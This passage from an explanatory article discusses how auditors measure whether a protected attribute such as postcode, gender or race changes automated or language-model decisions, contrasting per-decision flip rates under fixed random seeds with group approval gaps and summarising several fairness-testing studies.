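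But the result depends on how the program uses its random numbers. Suppose that for a northerner, the program uses the first number it draws to decide on the loan. For a southerner, it uses the first number to choose which of two southern branches will send the letter, and the second to decide on the loan. Even with the same seed, the two decisions then use different numbers, so in a cell with a 50% chance of approval, half the pairs will disagree. If a programmer moves the choice of branch to the end of the program, all the pairs will agree, although nobody's odds have changed.

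Both results are correct if R is the seed. If R is instead the number that decides the loan, postcode has no deterministic influence in either version. So an auditor who finds flips with a fixed seed should read the code before accusing the lender. But the order of the draws matters if the lender uses one seed for everybody, because the original version could then favour one side of the river for a whole day, as the morning coin did.

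### Replaying a language model's random choices

A language model gives a score to each word (or part of a word) that could come next, and a separate procedure, the sampler, picks one at random according to the scores. A sampler that uses the Gumbel-max trick adds a random number to each score and picks the word with the highest total.

*Gumbel Machine* (2026), a paper about generating altered versions of students' writing, describes recording these random numbers, changing the prompt and running the sampler again with the same numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to do this for text whose numbers nobody kept, by inferring values that could have produced it. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of sampler to look for bias. An auditor could take a model's letter refusing a loan, change the applicant's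 name and see what the model would have written with the same random numbers.

Whether postcode changes a particular decision depends on the sampler, even when the odds are the same. Suppose a model replies with one word, and gives "approve" a probability of 51% for a northerner and 49% for a southerner. One sampler draws a number between 0 and 1 and always assigns the lowest numbers to "approve". It approves northerners below 0.51 and southerners below 0.49, so changing the postcode changes the decision on 2% of draws. The Gumbel-max trick also gives 2%. A third sampler assigns the lowest numbers to whichever word is more likely. It approves northerners below 0.51 and southerners above 0.51, so changing the postcode reverses the decision on every draw.

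If the odds are exactly equal and the answer is one word, replaying the Gumbel numbers always gives the same answer, so this sampler can't reshuffle decisions. Reshuffling could still happen when a model explains its reasoning before it decides. A different name might change an early word, which could change the argument and then the decision, even if the overall chance of approval stayed the same.

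### A trait that nobody can replay

The loan officer who judges applicants by how they speak on the telephone hears each applicant only once, with one postcode, and has no random seed that a tester could fix. As Vegetabile points out, an individual effect compares two outcomes for the same person, and we observe only one of them.

An auditor could hire actors to argue or apologise on cue, giving a northern postcode in some calls and a southern one in others. This would expose the officer's double standard, but only because the auditor had guessed that arguing might matter and recorded it. If the officer was reacting to accents instead, the auditor might find nothing. Without the right guess, the auditor has only the approval rates and the limits they place on how many outcomes would switch if the postcode changed, and those limits can be very wide.

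If a southerner moves north and applies again, the auditor can treat the second decision as the missing outcome only by assuming that her finances, her manner and the officer's mood were the same both times. Vegetabile notes that designs that observe one person repeatedly depend on strong assumptions like this.

### Early tools for measuring influence

Researchers built tools to measure influence several years before Tschantz distinguished its two kinds. In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015), Datta, Datta and colleagues counted how often changing one feature changes a classification. They applied the measure to Google's advertisements by testing how changing a user's profile changed how often an advertisement appeared. The strongest influence they found was that of the user's language on an advertisement in Spanish. Because this test compares frequencies, which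 estimate odds, it would not detect reshuffling.

A year later, *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, by Datta, Sen and Zick, proposed a more flexible method. It replaces a feature with a value drawn at random from the population and measures the change in a chosen quantity, which can be one person's result, a group's approval rate or the gap between two groups. In their example, a moving company's program approves 20% of the women who apply for a job. Randomising the applicants' recorded gender leaves that figure unchanged, but randomising their ability to lift weights raises it. The program must therefore be using weightlifting ability rather than gender.

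They also trained models to predict income from census data, with and without gender as an input. For one type of model, randomising gender changed 3.6% of predictions when gender was an input and, necessarily, none when it wasn't. The correlation between gender and the predictions fell only slightly, from 0.218 to 0.215. So the method can distinguish a model that uses gender from one whose predictions only correlate with it, which comparing men's and women's results can't do. In another of their income models, marital status contributed more than sex did to the gap between the sexes.

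This method can give different answers for individuals and groups. Suppose the lender recorded the coin in the xor rule and half of all applicants lived on each side of the river. Randomising postcode would change half of the individual results, since half the time the new postcode would be on the same side as the old one, but postcode would have no influence on the gap between north and south. For a system with unrecorded randomness, Datta, Sen and Zick suggest comparing the probabilities of its outputs instead, and randomising postcode wouldn't change those under the xor rule.

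*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents Themis, a program that calculates separate scores for groups and individuals. Themis generates its own test forms and runs them through the software being tested. The group score is the difference between the highest and lowest approval rates among the groups. The causal score, for individuals, is the share of forms for which changing the characteristic changes the result. The paper tests twenty versions of eight systems that predict income or creditworthiness. Twelve of the versions came from research on avoiding discrimination. The table shows three versions, all trained on census data.

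| System | Gender: group score | Gender: causal score | Race: group score | Race: causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree designed not to discriminate by gender | 0.52% | 11.27% | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Naive Bayes model designed not to discriminate by race | 35.20% | 34.50% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Ordinary logistic regression | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 2.80% |

The decision tree treated women and men almost equally as groups, but changing a person's gender reversed the result for more than a tenth of the forms. The finished tree doesn't use randomness, so each reversal was a change in the chance of a favourable result, from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, rather than reshuffling. Gender therefore had probabilistic influence in opposite directions on people with different recorded features, and the effects cancelled in the totals.

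Themis would give misleading causal scores for a system that tosses a fresh coin for each form. It runs each form once and stores the result, so the xor rule and "outcome = R" would both score about 50%. An auditor can avoid this by listing the coin as another input, which the paper's definitions allow. The causal score would then be 100% for the xor rule and zero for the plain coin, and the group score would be zero for both.

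### Flip rates in recent audits

More recent tests often report flips alongside group rates. *HALF* (2025), a benchmark for language models, includes a recruitment test that reports the share of each group a model would admit and how often mentioning an applicant's gender or ethnicity changes the decision the model made on a neutral version. If a model gives inconsistent answers to the same input, the flip rate also includes changes caused by that inconsistency.

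*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that testing for flips located biased hiring decisions better than a method based on group averages. The paper judged every method by how well it identified decisions that flip, which favors testing for flips. The researchers also trained the hiring systems themselves, so the size of the advantage may differ in products that employers use.

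Name-swap audits of language models follow an older design in which researchers send employers matching résumés with different names. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to reshuffling. The researchers created 1,073 résumés, gave each one eight names associated with different combinations of race and gender, and had four language models summarise them for real job advertisements. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that assessed how well the applicant suited the job. Two of the four models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, then scored applicants from 1 to 10 in a simulated hiring process. The table shows how often two versions of the same applicant fell on opposite sides of a pass mark of 6.

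| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the assessing sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the assessing sentence, more decisions flipped, but the differences between groups became negligible. Nghiem and colleagues call this "symmetric instability" and note that an audit of group averages would not detect it.

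Reshuffling would produce this pattern, but there are two other possible explanations. The first is noise. The researchers also generated each summary twice under the same name, with different seeds, and compared the wording of the assessing sentence. Where changing the name made an unusually large difference to the wording, changing the seed did too in 72 to 88% of cases. If the two were unrelated, the figure would have been about 20%. Names therefore mostly affected summaries that were already unstable. Because this comparison concerns wording, it doesn't show how many of the 8.8% or 10.2% of decisions would have flipped with no change of name.

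The other explanation is that names had opposite effects on different résumés, as gender did in Themis's decision tree. The models in this study always chose the most likely next word, which left little randomness. If a particular résumé reliably passed under one name and reliably failed under another, the name changed its odds of passing, which is probabilistic influence. Two runs per name are too few to show which flips were reliable.

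### Pain, race and the same seed

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, report flips, floors and net differences together. They asked language models to assess patients in pain, changing only the patient's race and sex, which they stated or implied with a name. They compared each patient's assessment with that of a white man who had the same symptoms.

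In their first study, they ran four models on their own computer, using six cases and five seeds. The table shows how often two responses differed on whether to recommend a strong opioid when the prompt stated race and sex.

| Model | Same patient, different seeds (the floor) | Different patient, different seeds | Different patient, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.9% | 19.3% | 5.7% |
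| Ministral 3 14B | 17.1% | 18.8% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 6.2% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.9% | 4.5% | 2.9% |

With different seeds, changing the patient's identity produced only slightly more disagreement than changing nothing. For Gemma, the rates were 19.3% and 17.9%, so an audit that reported only the first would have greatly exaggerated the effect of race and sex. Using the same seed removed most of the disagreement for three of the models.

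The last column is the closest any of these studies comes to measuring deterministic influence by a protected attribute. With the same seed, changing the patient's race or sex reversed 5.7% of Gemma's recommendations, and none of the net differences between patients was statistically significant. But six cases are too few to establish that the odds were equal, and the study couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Young and Matthews also never sent an identical prompt twice with the same seed, so some of these reversals might have happened even without a change in race or sex.

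Their second, larger study covered 17 models in 24 configurations and added 50 cases written by a clinician. None of its 1,386 comparisons between patients was significant after a correction for the number of tests. Under a less strict correction, applied to each model's results separately, six were significant. In all six, the model gave Black patients higher pain ratings or offered them opioids more often.

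With different seeds, the flip rate was typically half a percentage point above the floor. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula above translates that excess into a typical gap of about 7 percentage points in probability, since the square root of 0.005 is about 0.07. These gaps could cancel in the averages if they favoured one group in some cases and another in others. An excess this small could also be due to chance.

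The second study also shows how hard it is for an outsider to repeat a commercial model's random draws. Two of the configurations didn't use the seeds. In 11 of the 22 that accepted them, answers for different patients disagreed about as often with the same seed as with different ones.

Young and Matthews describe a similar lack of net differences in a preregistered audit by Vohra and Ravikiran. The audit covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and changed only the names on applications. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants mattered about as much as the names did.

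### Training the same model again

Randomness in training also affects a model's decisions. When Ganesh and colleagues retrained a network many times, the gap between women's and men's error rates varied considerably. It would have held steady if retraining had only reshuffled which women and which men were misclassified.

A paired test on one finished model can't reveal reshuffling of this kind. Suppose an employer trains 100 models with different seeds and uses only one. For one applicant profile, 50 of the models accept the man and reject the woman, and the other 50 do the opposite. Sex decides the result for this profile in every finished model, but before training, a man and a woman with the profile have the same 50% chance of being accepted. To detect the reshuffling, an auditor would have to run the same pairs through many retrained models. Ganesh and colleagues compared women's and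 men's error rates, which don't show how often changing a person's sex would have reversed the result.

### What it would take to isolate reshuffling

To show that a protected attribute reshuffles decisions, a study would have to establish that the odds within a cell are equal and that outcomes still switch on the same draw. Establishing equal odds takes many runs. In a cell with a 50% chance of approval, estimating the gap to within 5 percentage points takes about 770 runs of each version of the form. Young and Matthews ran each version of the clinician's cases three times, and Nghiem and colleagues generated each summary twice. Both designs can average over many cases, but the average could be the same whether the odds are equal in every cell or unequal in ways that cancel out.

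The researchers would then have to send identical forms with identical seeds and confirm that the results always agree. If the results did agree, any flips between women and men on the same seed would be deterministic influence, at least for that program and its sampler. This would be easiest to test with a model running on the researchers' own computer, where they could fix the seed, control the hardware and replace the sampler to see whether the flips still occur.
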